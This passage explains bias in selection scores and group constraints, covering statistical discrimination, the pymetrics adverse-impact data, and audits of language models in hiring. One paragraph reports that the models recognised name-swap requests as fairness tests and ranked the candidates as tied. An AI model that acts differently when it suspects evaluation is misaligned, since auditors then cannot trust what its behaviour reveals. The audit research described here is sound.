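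Vardasbi and colleagues propose dividing the disfavoured group's scores by the factor that makes the two groups' distributions most alike. This works only if the groups have similar distributions of true utility. On the 2009 scores from the Indian engineering exam, the method gave estimates of 0.727 for a true factor of 0.8 and 0.547 for a true factor of 0.6. Both estimates are about 9% too low, probably because women's scores were already lower before the researchers added any bias, and the estimates included that gap. The correction failed in two Yahoo setups where one group's average relevance was 0.3 times the other's.

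Researchers can't tell from clicks alone how much of a gap between groups is bias. They can move a profile on the page to see how position affects clicks, but they can't change a real candidate's group. Correspondence experiments can vary the group only because they use fictitious candidates.

### Scores that are less accurate for one group

Suppose a test measures true utility plus random error, with no bias against anyone. People with very high scores have usually had some luck as well as ability, so a sensible selector adjusts their scores towards the average:

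estimated utility = (1 − ρ) × group mean + ρ × test score

The reliability, ρ, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in utility. At ρ = 1 the selector trusts the test completely, and at ρ = 0 everyone in a group gets the same estimate.

Phelps (1972), in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism*, used this idea to explain how an unprejudiced employer could still treat people differently by race or sex. Economists call this statistical discrimination. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, worked out what happens when a test is less reliable for one group.

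For example, two groups of equal size might have true utilities with the same normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the test's reliability is 0.8 for group A and 0.5 for group B, and the selector takes the top 1% by estimated utility, the cutoff is about 1.91.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate for someone with a test score of 2 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
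| Test score needed for a place | 2.38 | 3.81 |
| Selection rate | 1.65% | 0.35% |
| Chance of a place for someone with a true utility of 2.5 | 59% | 9% |

The impact ratio is 0.21, even though the groups are equally good and the selector has made the best possible estimate for each candidate. The selector gives less weight to B's scores and pulls them closer to the mean, so very few B candidates are rated highly enough to be selected.

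Aigner and Cain pointed out that if employers pay each worker their estimated productivity, both groups earn the same on average, because the test underrates B's strongest members and overrates its weakest. These errors don't balance out in a top-n selection, because B's weaker members are still far below the cutoff when overrated, while its strongest members lose their places when underrated.

If the selector ranks by raw test scores instead, the two selection rates swap exactly, to 0.35% for A and 1.65% for B. This happens because B's noisier scores spread more widely, as in the model by Emelianov and colleagues. An inaccurate test can therefore help or harm a group, depending on whether the selector adjusts for the inaccuracy. Whether the selector adjusts also affects whether a group constraint would improve the selection.

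Phelps also considered an employer who believes that one group has a lower mean. If the selector thinks B's mean is −0.3, its estimate for a B candidate with a test score of 2 falls from 1.0 to 0.85. This reduction is utility bias if the belief is wrong. If the belief is right, the estimates are correct on average, but a strong candidate is still rated lower because of other people in the group. Correspondence experiments cannot distinguish such beliefs from dislike, because either would lead an employer to call back fewer applicants whose names suggest they belong to the group.

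Scores can be less accurate for a group when assessors have little experience judging its members. Emelianov and colleagues suggest that this may apply to women candidates for top executive jobs, and note that France's 40 largest listed companies had only one woman as chief executive between 2016 and 2020. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (Lee, Padh and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in lending. A model has fewer records to learn from for people whom banks used to exclude, so it may overstate the risk of lending to them.

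### Real differences in the quality measured

A score gap can also reflect a real difference in the qualities the selector needs, even if the difference comes from earlier unfairness. Someone who went to a school without a good mathematics teacher may know less mathematics at 18, and an accurate test will show it.

Neal and Johnson (1996), in *The Role of Premarket Factors in Black-White Wage Differences*, studied test scores that young Americans had obtained before most of them started full-time work. Among people with equal scores, the wage gap between Black and white women disappeared, and so did much of the gap between Black and white men. Neal and Johnson traced part of the difference in scores to family background and schooling. This suggests that much of the wage gap came from skill differences that existed before employers assessed them, although it doesn't rule out discrimination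 in hiring.

A randomised experiment gives more direct evidence that early opportunities matter. In the 1980s, Tennessee assigned young children at random to small or regular classes. *The Effect of Attending a Small Class in the Early Grades on College-Test Taking and Middle School Test Results* (Krueger and Whitmore, 2001) found that children from the small classes were more likely to take a college entrance exam years later, and that the effect was larger for minority students.

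Such a difference may or may not count as real, depending on when the selector measures utility. If students from weaker schools start behind but catch up by graduation, an entrance exam may predict their first-year grades correctly but underestimate their final results.

### Comparing later performance at equal scores

The standard way to look for bias in a score is to check how people with equal scores perform later. Cleary (1968), in *Test Bias*, defined a test as biased if its predictions for members of a group are consistently too high or too low. Researchers apply this definition by plotting later performance against score, fitting a regression line for each group, and comparing the lines. If B's line is higher, members of B do better than members of A with the same score, so the score understates their utility.

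In the ten-candidate example with a bias factor of 0.7, A3 scores 6 and delivers a utility of 6, while B1 scores 6.3 and delivers 9. An employer who hired everyone would find that each extra point of score corresponded to 1 unit of utility in group A and 1.43 in group B. Cleary studied Black and white students at three colleges. At two, she found no significant difference between the two groups' regression lines. At the third, Black students got lower grades than their test scores predicted.

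The five causes lead to different patterns:

| Cause | How B performs compared with A at equal scores |
| --- | --- |
| Evaluators mark B down | Better |
| The score measures the wrong thing | The same on what the score measures, but not on what the selector wants |
| The model learned from biased choices | Better, unless those choices also serve as the measure of performance |
| The test is less accurate for B | With raw scores, worse at the top and better at the bottom; with adjusted scores, the same |
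| B has lower average utility | The same if scores are exact, slightly worse if they are noisy |

In the health study by Obermeyer and colleagues, the software passed the test when they compared costs but failed when they compared illness, which fits the pattern for a wrong measure.

When the groups really differ, noise can make an unbiased score look biased. If B's true mean is 0.3 below A's and the test has a reliability of 0.5 for both groups, members of B have an expected utility 0.15 lower than members of A with the same score. The test then appears to favour B, although it adds only random error. Noise can also hide real bias. If assessors in the same example marked everyone in B down by 0.3, the two lines would coincide, and the employer would conclude that the scores were fair. To interpret the lines, the employer also needs to know how reliable the scores are.

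The comparison fails if the performance ratings have the same bias as the scores. Suppose B1's supervisor also applies a factor of 0.7. B1 delivers 9 but gets a rating of 6.3, which is what the original score predicted, so the biased score seems accurate. Universities could have this problem if they check hiring scores against students' ratings of teaching, in which Kahn and colleagues found bias against women. If only the ratings are biased, a fair hiring score will seem too generous to women.

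Selection creates another problem because employers see the performance only of people they hire. If they hire strictly by score, comparing the groups at the same score is still valid above the cutoff, but there may be too few people from B to fit a line. In the ten-candidate example, there is only one. If employers also use interview results that aren't in the data, the comparison can be badly wrong. For example, an employer might have 100 applicants from each group with a score of 70, half of whom would do the job well in either group. It hires the 50 best interviewees from A and only the 10 best from B. If 35 of those from A and 9 of those from B do well, the success rate is 70% for A and 90% for B. The score then seems to understate B's performance, even though it means the same for both groups, because the employer held B to a higher standard in the interview.

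Wage data have the same weakness. *The Measured Black-White Wage Gap among Women Is Too Small* (Neal, 2004) showed that leaving out women without jobs makes the gap look considerably smaller than it is. The earlier comparison by Neal and Johnson is therefore weaker evidence for women than it first seemed.

Selecting some people whom the score would reject can provide the missing evidence. A bank, for example, never finds out whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid. Lee and colleagues simulated a lender that makes more loans where its predictions are most uncertain, and found that this could improve measures of fairness without reducing the lender's expected returns. They also warn that this approach makes decisions partly random, so two similar applicants may get different answers, which could break discrimination law.

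## Do the AI systems that now score applicants treat groups differently?

Some do, but the size and direction of the gaps vary with the job, the model and how researchers ask the question. The best data on real applicants come from one vendor, whose models recommended Black and Asian applicants far less often than other groups for a minority of jobs. In controlled tests of language models, most gaps are small, and researchers disagree about which groups the models favour.

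### Four million applications to one vendor

Outside researchers rarely see the scores that hiring software gives to real people. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses such scores from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants for other firms. The data cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

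Applicants play online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics takes the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role and trains a model to tell them apart from random people in its database. A new applicant's score, between 0 and 1, reflects how much they play like the current employees. The model recommends anyone who scores above 0.5. Bommasani and colleagues treat everyone else as rejected, because the average position drew 2,404 applications and employers were unlikely to look at people the model hadn't recommended.

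They applied the four-fifths test to all the applications together, then to each position separately. They counted a position as showing adverse impact only if it failed the test and the difference was statistically significant.

| Group | Recommended, all positions together | Impact ratio, all positions together | Positions with adverse impact | Same, after correction for multiple tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
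| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 17.6% | 10.6% |

Testing hundreds of positions will turn up some gaps by chance. The correction in the last column limits the expected share of false alarms to 5% of the positions it flags. For Black applicants, it flags 82 of the 772 positions with enough data, so about four of those could be false alarms. Small samples are also unlikely to explain the gaps, since the same test flags hardly any positions for Hispanic applicants, who are nearly as numerous in the data as Black applicants.

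The gaps in the flagged positions were large. Black applicants sent these positions 39,986 applications, about a quarter of their total. Another 11,513 of these would have been recommended if the models had recommended Black applicants as often as the most favoured group, an average shortfall of 29 percentage points. For Asian applicants, the shortfall was 25 points across 115,317 applications. The results also varied by occupation. Black applicants had an overall impact ratio of 0.94 in sales jobs and 0.65 in architecture and engineering, though the second figure covers only eight positions.

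About 60% of applicants did not state their race. Bommasani and colleagues think they have undercounted the adverse impact as a result, partly because they had to leave out positions where fewer than 30 applicants stated it. That makes sense for the number of positions affected, but the percentages could be too high or too low if applicants who state their race score differently from those who don't.

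### Why the overall figures looked acceptable

Researchers from pymetrics had earlier analysed all the applications together and found no gaps that would prompt scrutiny under US guidelines. One reason is that most positions did not show adverse impact, which diluted the gaps in those that did. Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out when positions are combined. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the study's researchers, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs.

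Pooling can even hide a gap that is the same in every job, if the groups apply for different jobs. Here is an invented example:

| Job | White applicants | Recommended | Black applicants | Recommended | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warehouse | 500 | 400 (80%) | 800 | 480 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Finance | 500 | 200 (40%) | 200 | 60 (30%) | 0.75 |
| Both | 1,000 | 600 (60%) | 1,000 | 540 (54%) | 0.90 |

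Both jobs fail the four-fifths test, but the combined ratio passes at 0.90 because most of the Black applicants applied for the job that is easier to get. Bommasani and colleagues do not work out how much each of these effects contributed at pymetrics. They argue that the guidelines call for separate figures anyway, since the guidelines are meant to identify discrimination by a single employer in a particular job.

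### What the pymetrics data leave open

The models recommended everyone above a fixed score, on average 58% of a position's applicants. This was not a top-n selection, since nobody missed out because someone else did better. The typical employer still had around 1,400 people to choose from, and some clients had pymetrics sort applicants into finer tiers, such as fifths. Stricter cutoffs would probably have widened the gaps. If the scores were normally distributed, recommendation rates of 58.3% for white applicants and 52.5% for Black applicants would imply a gap of about 0.15 standard deviations. A cutoff that only 10% of white applicants passed would then give Black applicants an impact ratio of 0.77, which fails the test that the pooled figures passed.

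The gaps arose even though pymetrics tries to remove bias from every model it builds. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and confirmed that their training included a constraint against adverse impact. The gaps may have arisen because a model can treat groups equally in the data used to build it but unequally among applicants for a particular job. Training on current employees may also contribute. If most of a firm's staff come from one group, and groups differ slightly in how they play the games, a model that favors applicants who play like the staff will tend to favor that group. The study doesn't test either explanation.

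It also doesn't test whether the scores predict job performance, because Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how well anyone worked. They therefore can't say whether the people the models rejected would have been good at the job. Their data show a score gap and its effect on selection, but they don't establish utility bias.

The same people also tended to be rejected repeatedly. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If each position had rejected applicants independently at the average rate of 41.8%, the figure would be about 3%. Applicants can play the games only once every 330 days, so one poor session can count against them in every application they make during that time.

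Bommasani and colleagues suspect that reliance on a single vendor causes this pattern, because they found no such excess among the fictitious applicants that Kline, Rose and Walters sent to large US companies. This comparison is weak evidence, because those applicants had randomly assigned, roughly equal qualifications, which gave companies little reason to all reject the same one. Real applicants differ in ability, and some would be rejected more often than others even if every employer used a different vendor.

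### Swapping names on the same application

The pymetrics models score applicants on games they play, while a language model can read a résumé directly. Researchers test language models much as they test human employers, by changing only the name on an application.

Audit results conflict. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) sorts eight earlier audits of language models by their findings. Two found that the models favoured women and minorities, four found the opposite, and two had mixed results. Differences between models can't fully explain this, because studies of GPT-3.5 alone also conflict.

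Some of the worst results for Black applicants come from software that retrieves the résumés most similar to a job description. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* describes a simulation by Wilson and Caliskan in which some systems discriminated significantly by race and gender, especially against Black men. According to *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), the systems preferred résumés with white-associated names in 85% of the tests. The preference in any one test could be slight, because the 85% figure measures only how often it occurred.

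*Small Changes, Large Consequences*, a 2025 paper by Seshadri and colleagues, tested how language models summarise synthetic résumés and how retrieval models rank them when details that signal race or gender are altered. Changing the race produced meaningful differences in the summaries more often than changing the gender did. The rankings were sensitive to both, but control edits unrelated to demographics could move them about as much. Part of what looks like discrimination in such a test may therefore be general instability, which is bad for individual applicants but doesn't necessarily disadvantage one group.

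Several audits have found gender bias in favor of women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes the JobFair benchmark, in which seven of ten models were significantly biased against men in at least one of three industries. It also describes a study by David Rozado, in which nearly all of 22 models favored women across 70 professions.

Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, tested 20 models on decisions that benefit the person chosen, such as a promotion, a mortgage or a place at an elite university. Each model chose between a man and a woman based on their documents, and each pair of documents appeared twice, with the genders swapped. The models chose the woman in 56.4% of about 24,000 decisions, which gives men an impact ratio of 0.77. When Rozado removed the line stating each person's gender but left the names, the women's share fell to 54.1%.

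The preference did not extend to bad outcomes such as layoffs and evictions, where the models chose men 51.3% of the time. Differences between ethnic groups were tiny. Only a few of the situations involved employment, so the 56.4% figure is not an estimate of the preference in hiring.

### How the format of an audit changes its result

Rozado notes that the preference for women in the earlier hiring research appeared when models compared two résumés but not when they assessed résumés one at a time. Lukk reports a similar contradiction in work by Nghiem and colleagues. GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B preferred female names when choosing from a set of candidates, but suggested lower salaries for women when they considered each candidate alone.

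To isolate the effect of format, Lukk gave 14 models the same 600 requests for charitable aid, not job applications, in several formats. When the models rated requests one at a time, they gave slightly higher priority to those from ethnic minorities. When they ranked requests side by side, they placed some of the same groups slightly lower.

The racial disparity also depended on how obvious the test was. In one task, the models divided $10,000 among several claimants. When the requests were identical except for the names, the models mostly split the money equally, and the disparity was $36. When the claimants' stories also differed, the disparity was $121. Both sums are small compared with the effect of the reason people needed help, such as a layoff or drinking.

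Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, checked whether the reversal between rating and ranking also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They wrote 12 fictitious profiles for each field and paired each profile with 40 names that signal race and gender. Five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 40,726 requests. The models rated single profiles from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked profiles in groups of four.

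Vohra and Ravikiran did not find the reversal. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Black applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher than white applicants', about half the advantage in Lukk's experiment. In the yes-or-no format, the models said yes to 56% of applicants, and the gap in callbacks was 0.2 percentage points.

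How reassuring this is depends on the smallest gap the experiment could detect, which was 0.22 standard deviations for its least precise measure. A gap that size between two bell curves would give an impact ratio of about 0.55 at the top 1%, so a selector couldn't safely ignore it.

The hiring results are much more precise because Vohra and Ravikiran later added 12,000 places to the ranking experiment. The extra data rule out a penalty for Black applicants of more than 0.052 places in a ranking of four. A penalty of that size is roughly 0.05 standard deviations and would still leave an impact ratio of nearly 0.9 at the top 1%. This is good evidence that, on average across these five models, a Black-sounding name does not lower an applicant's ranking much, though an individual model could be worse.

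A candidate's position in the list mattered at least as much. The first of four candidates gained 0.11 places, about twice the largest demographic effect in the same format, although the difference is within the margin of error. In Rozado's experiment, the models chose the first candidate 57.2% of the time. Favoring candidates by position harms a group only if list order is related to group membership, as it might be when surnames are alphabetized. An employer can avoid the problem by shuffling the applicants.

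The order in which candidates are presented is more dangerous for an auditor. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) gave six models pairs of candidates with identical qualifications and stated their demographics. The main experiment always put the candidate from the more privileged group first, and all six models favoured that candidate when they had to choose one. When the researchers also reversed the order and averaged the results, the models leaned towards the marginalised candidate. An auditor who had used only the original order could have reported the opposite bias.

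Bhargava and colleagues also compared asking who is likely to be picked with asking who should be. In one example, two equally qualified people of different races compete for an interview for a field service technician job. Claude Opus 4.6 predicted that the more privileged candidate would get the interview, citing documented discrimination, but chose the other candidate when asked who should get it. A recruiter who asks which applicant is most likely to be hired may therefore get a prediction of other employers' bias and mistake it for an assessment of merit.

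Audits can also go wrong in more ordinary ways. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions, Black applicants seemed to do 0.32 points worse, but the Black names in that part of the experiment were on weaker applications. When the researchers compared comparable applications, the effect of the new wording was 0.01 points.

### Occupations where the gaps point in opposite directions

Averaging can hide gaps in an audit of language models, as it did in the pooled pymetrics figures. Researchers at Bocconi University in Milan tested for this in a gender study published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026. Elass (2024) had preregistered the design in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*. Language models would write CVs for job seekers described as women, as men or without a gender, and language models would then screen the CVs.

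In the main experiment reported in Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), six models each wrote 60 résumés for each of 98 occupations (35,280 in total). The average gap in screening scores between men and women was close to zero, but women were at a disadvantage in some occupations where most workers are men and at an advantage in some where most are women. The results also depended on the model and on whether the researchers conveyed gender through a name or stated it explicitly.

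In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, comments on the study. He puts the score gap at about 2.7% in the most segregated occupations, a bias factor of about 0.97. Where fewer than 10% of workers are women, female candidates were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass the first screen. That gap is more serious when fewer people pass. Women's impact ratio is about 0.90 if half the men pass, but about 0.52 if only 10% do.

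Carrasco Farré thinks these opposing gaps explain why earlier studies contradicted one another. This is probably part of the explanation, since two audits of different occupations could find opposite biases in the same model. But the gaps can't explain why a model favours women in one format and men in another for the same jobs, or why the results for race conflict.

The study also shows how gender can influence a score even without a name. After the researchers removed direct references to gender, a classifier could still identify the assigned gender from the remaining text with 81% accuracy. The models had written different résumés for men and women, so deleting the name at the screening stage would not have removed those differences.

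### What a name swap leaves out

A name-swap test can show that a name caused a difference in scores. But the test changes only the name, and real applicants from different groups differ in other ways too.

Suppose a model ignores names but takes 5 points off for a career break of more than a year. If 30% of the women and 10% of the men in a pool have had such a break, the deduction lowers the women's average score by 1 point more than the men's. A name-swap test would show no gap. Whether this difference is an error depends on whether people who have taken such a break do the job less well.

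The pymetrics system is a real case of the same problem. Its games do not overtly contain demographic information, so there is no name to swap, yet gaps between groups still appeared. Data on real applicants capture every route by which scores can differ between groups, but they can't separate unfair markdowns from real differences in ability. A name-swap test can show that a difference is unfair, but it captures only one of those routes, so a system can pass it and still have a low impact ratio in practice.

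Names are also a weak signal of group membership. Vohra and Ravikiran point out that names suggest social class as well as race, and that a model may not recognize these signals equally well for every group. Dialect can affect models differently. Lukk cites research by Hofmann and colleagues in which language models expressed positive attitudes about African Americans when asked directly, but made very negative associations when only a text's dialect indicated the writer's race.

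Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Vohra and Ravikiran asked the models what they thought the requests were for. When the candidates differed only in their names, the models called the request a fairness or bias test 89% of the time without any prompting, and they ranked all of these candidate sets as tied. They did the same when candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and they usually took those requests for fairness tests too. The experiment therefore can't show whether the models tied the candidates because they recognised a test or because the applications were the same. When the candidates' qualifications also varied, the models mentioned a fairness test only 2% of the time, so results from that format are a better guide to ordinary use.

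Finally, a model that passes an audit may acquire a bias later if it learns from the results of its own decisions. Yildirim (2026), in *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On*, reports an experiment by researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago. Language models assigned candidates from four invented ethnic groups to jobs and learned after each decision whether the hire had succeeded. All the candidates were equally likely to succeed, but the models formed stereotypes about the groups, more readily than people who had played the same game. In the human version, a player who hired a member of the "Tufa" as a doctor and got bad feedback was unlikely to hire another Tufa as a doctor, so had little chance to learn that the first result was bad luck.

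## Why does biased utility count as a reason for a group constraint?

If a selector's scores are too low for one group, it will sometimes turn down the better candidate. Reserving places for that group can undo some of these mistakes and so improve the selection by the selector's own standard. This makes bias an unusual reason for a group constraint, because it should persuade even someone who cares only about picking the best people. The argument has four premises:

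1. The scores understate the true utility of one group.
2. The selector cannot or will not correct the scores candidate by candidate.
3. Within each group, a higher score still indicates a better candidate.
4. The constraint brings the selection closer to the one that exact scores would give.

### Are the scores too low, and by enough?

When group B's scores are 30% too low, the top four of the ten candidates by score are A1, A2, B1 and A3, and their true utilities add up to 33. If the selector has to take at least two people from B, B2 replaces A3, and the total rises to 34, the highest possible.

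If the same ten scores are instead exact, B2 is worth 4.9 and A3 is worth 6. The same constraint then lowers the total from 30.3 to 29.2.

| How far B's scores fall below true utility | Bias factor | True total, top four by score | True total, at least two from B | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not at all | 1 | 30.3 | 29.2 | −1.1 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 31.0 | 30.4 | −0.6 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 33.0 | 34.0 | +1.0 |
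| 50% | 0.5 | 36.6 | 40.4 | +3.8 |

The selector sees the same ten numbers in every row, so finding out which row is true requires outside evidence, such as how people with equal scores later perform.

The second row shows that the constraint doesn't always raise the total when scores are biased. Replacing a candidate from A who scores a with a candidate from B who scores b raises the total only if the bias factor is below b/a. Here b/a is 4.9/6, or about 0.82. If a selector thinks B's scores are either exact or 30% too low, the constraint raises the expected total only when the selector considers it at least 52% likely that they are too low.

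### Why not correct the scores?

Dividing B's scores by 0.7 would make the constraint unnecessary. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that hiring committees are "either unwilling or unable" to make this correction. Celis and colleagues give several reasons for this, including that training people to overcome their own biases has had limited success and that a selector who wants to rescale the scores may not know the bias factor.

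An assessor who deliberately marks a group down can also defeat any rescaling. If the assessor expects the selector to divide by 0.7, they can score B's candidates at 49% of their true utility, and dividing will restore them only to 70%. A floor of two places is harder to get around, since B1 and B2 get in however low their scores. But the floor doesn't apply to the next stage, and Celis and colleagues point out that a biased manager can interview the required candidates and then hire none of them.

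Not knowing the exact bias factor is a weaker reason to prefer a constraint. Dividing B's scores by any factor between 0.44 and 0.82 selects the same four people as a floor of two, and dividing by any factor between 0.21 and 0.44 selects the same people as a floor of three. Anyone who chooses between these floors is therefore implicitly making a rough judgement about the size of the bias.

### Is the order within each group still informative?

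A constraint sets how many people come from B, but the scores still determine which ones. If B's scores were random within the group, each B candidate selected would have an expected utility of 5, the group's average. The floor of two would then replace A3, whose utility is 6, with a B candidate whose expected utility is 5, lowering the expected total from 29 to 28.

The order within a group can also be wrong when some members face an additional bias. Suppose B2 also belongs to a second disfavoured group, again with a factor of 0.7. B2's score is then 7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 3.43, just behind B3's 3.5. With a floor of two, the selector takes B1 and B3, and the true total is 32, one point less than with no constraint. *Fairness in Ranking, Part I*, by Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich, describes a related problem with representation, in which a selection can include the right share of women and the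 right share of Black candidates but too few Black women.

### How many places?

In the example with a factor of 0.7, a floor of one changes nothing because B1 already has a place. A floor of two produces the best selection. A floor of three replaces A2 with B3 and lowers the true total to 31, so the selector would do better with no constraint, even though the scores are biased.

Since nobody sees the true utilities, the right floor usually has to come from assuming that true utility has the same distribution in both groups. Every candidate is then equally likely to hold any given place in the true ranking, and Celis and colleagues prove that group B's expected share of the best n equals its share of the pool. B makes up half of the ten candidates, which suggests a floor of two of the four places. If the groups differ in true utility, a proportional floor may be too high or too low.

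### Two assumptions about merit

Nobody can observe true utility when selecting, so calling a selection procedure fair requires an assumption about that utility. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) worked out what follows from each of two opposite assumptions, "what you see is what you get" and "we're all equal".

Under the first assumption, that scores are nearly accurate, a selector can be fair by treating people with similar scores similarly. The second assumption is that the groups really are equal. If so, giving them similar outcomes rules out discrimination, which Friedler and colleagues define as widening or narrowing the real differences between groups. *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) notes that the two assumptions contradict each other when the data show a gap between groups.

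Which assumption is reasonable depends partly on what the selector wants. A college looking for students who have already achieved a lot may reasonably trust an exam, unless the questions favour people from one culture. Friedler and colleagues cite research finding that SAT verbal questions work differently for African American test-takers. Another college may want students with innate potential, whatever their schooling. The same exam could measure achievement accurately for the first college but greatly underestimate the potential of poorly taught students applying to the second.

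A third college might want admissions to act as a social equaliser, with applicants from different classes getting in at about the same rate. It could adopt "we're all equal" without believing it. Friedler and colleagues allow for this reading, in which the groups differ but the college ignores the difference because it comes from things applicants couldn't control, such as the local school. They draw on John Roemer, who argues that people disagree about the age at which society should stop levelling the playing field and start holding individuals responsible for their choices.

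Only the factual reading supports the argument from bias. A selector who merely decides to treat the groups as equal may have a good moral reason to choose B2 over A3, but can't promise that the selection will improve. If B2 really is worth 4.9, choosing it over A3 lowers the selection's utility by 1.1 points.

The truth can also lie between the two assumptions. Friedler and colleagues describe two groups that really differ, and a biased measurement that exaggerates the difference. Giving both groups the same outcomes then overcorrects and discriminates against the group that performs better. In the 10% row of the table, for example, B's true mean would be 3.9 against A's 6, so most of the gap in scores would be real.

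Researchers on fair ranking have mostly adopted the view that "we're all equal". Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich classify seven of the eight score-based ranking methods in their survey under this view, and the eighth as compatible with any view. The classification is partly their own interpretation, since some of the papers never say that the scores are wrong.

Celis and colleagues adopt a version of the assumption in one of their simulations of India's engineering entrance exam. Because some scores are negative, they add 105 points to each woman's score, multiply the result by 1.076, and then subtract 105. They chose the multiplier to give women the same mean as men. They justify raising the scores by arguing that fewer girls than boys attend primary school in India and many have to leave early, so a woman who matches a man's score will probably do better once admitted. That is plausible,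 and the institutes could check it against students' later grades, but the size of the correction comes entirely from the assumption of equal means.

### How bias became the reason

Computer scientists proposed rules about group representation before anyone had shown that such rules could improve a selection. Yang and Stoyanovich (2016), in *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs*, compared a group's share of the top 10, the top 20 and so on with its share of the pool, giving more weight to the highest places. They mentioned that such measures could help engineers correct for data biased by past discrimination. But the measures don't use true utility, and under two of the three, having too many women near the top makes a ranking less fair, just as having too few does.

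In *Ranking with Fairness Constraints*, Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi (2017) let users set a minimum and maximum number of items from each group in every prefix (the first i places, for any i), then looked for the most valuable ranking within those limits. They were worried about image searches that promote stereotypes and news feeds that spread extremism, but did not dispute the values they were maximising. According to Singh and Joachims, most fairness constraints in earlier ranking research restricted each group's share in this way.

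Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues (2017), in *FA\*IR*, came closer to the argument from bias. They pointed out that if Black pilots get fewer chances to fly, they accumulate fewer flight hours, so ranking pilots by flight hours carries that unfairness into the ranking. Their method guarantees a group a minimum share of every prefix of the ranking, with some allowance for chance, and they argued that it "can bound the effect of that bias". In the ten-candidate example, when the bias factor is below 4/9, all four places go to A and the true total falls to 28. Reserving at least one place for the other group keeps the total at 33, and reserving at least two keeps it at 34, however severe the bias.

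But Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues still calculated utility from the possibly biased scores, so putting B2 ahead of A3 could only count as a loss. They also expected users to know already that a group's low ranking had inappropriate grounds, and to take the minimum share from a law or a voluntary commitment. In one example, a search for economists on the job site XING, women held one of the top 10 places but 27% of the top 40. They didn't know how XING ranked people, so they assumed that gender had played a part.

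In 2018, Kleinberg and Raghavan made bias the starting point of their study of the Rooney Rule, which requires a shortlist to include at least one candidate from an underrepresented group. The National Football League introduced the rule in 2002 because it had so few African American head coaches, and many companies later adopted versions of it. Supporters said that bias was keeping deserving candidates off shortlists. Critics replied that a shortlist drawn entirely from the majority might contain the strongest candidates, especially if few others had applied, and that interviewing weaker candidates could reinforce stereotypes.

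Both sides made claims about the shortlist's quality, but nobody had worked out mathematically whether the rule would raise or lower it. Kleinberg and Raghavan assumed that the scores were biased and judged the rule by the finalists' true utility. They found that the rule could raise or lower that utility, depending on the size of the bias, the number of minority candidates and the distribution of talent.

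Two years later, Celis and colleagues extended this approach to ordered rankings. They wrote that earlier research on constraints had taken its fairness goals as given and assumed unbiased utilities. That is true of the 2017 paper by Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi, but Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues had already allowed for biased qualifications.

*Maxmin-Fair Ranking* (García-Soriano and Bonchi, 2021) soon cited the new result, along with legal requirements, as a reason to consider only rankings that satisfy group constraints. The older approach continues in *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026), which includes a measure that subtracts one group's selection rate from the other's and treats zero as parity, whether or not the scores are accurate.

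### Reasons that would survive exact scores

If someone made every score exact tomorrow, the argument from bias would no longer apply. Several other reasons for a constraint would.

One reason for a group constraint is diversity. Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi give the example of a search for "jaguar", where the user might mean the car or the animal, so a page only about cars is a poor result even if each link is excellent. A university may also want students from a range of backgrounds. In both cases the value of the selection depends on more than its members' individual values, so the top n may not be the best set even when the scores are exact.

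Equal opportunity can be another reason, depending on what people mean by it. Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich describe a formal version, in which the most qualified person should win regardless of how they became qualified. Substantive versions also consider whether people had comparable chances earlier in life. A luck egalitarian, who thinks people shouldn't lose out because of circumstances they didn't choose, might rank each group separately and take a set number from each. This could select the same people as a constraint meant to correct bias. A follower of John Rawls might accept some unfairness in the current contest to make people's future prospects more equal.

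An employer that once excluded a group may also owe places to members of that group to make up for the exclusion, and sometimes the law requires a minimum level of representation. Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues cite Spain, where women must make up at least 40% of political candidates in larger voting districts.

These reasons can justify accepting a lower total utility, whereas the argument from bias is that a constraint raises it. The two kinds of reason also lead to different floors. Spain's law sets 40% regardless of the size of any bias, while a floor meant to correct scores should change with the estimate of bias and disappear once the scores are accurate. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that even people with broader or longer-term reasons for diversity generally need to know how a rule affects the quality of the current shortlist.

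### The objection from merit

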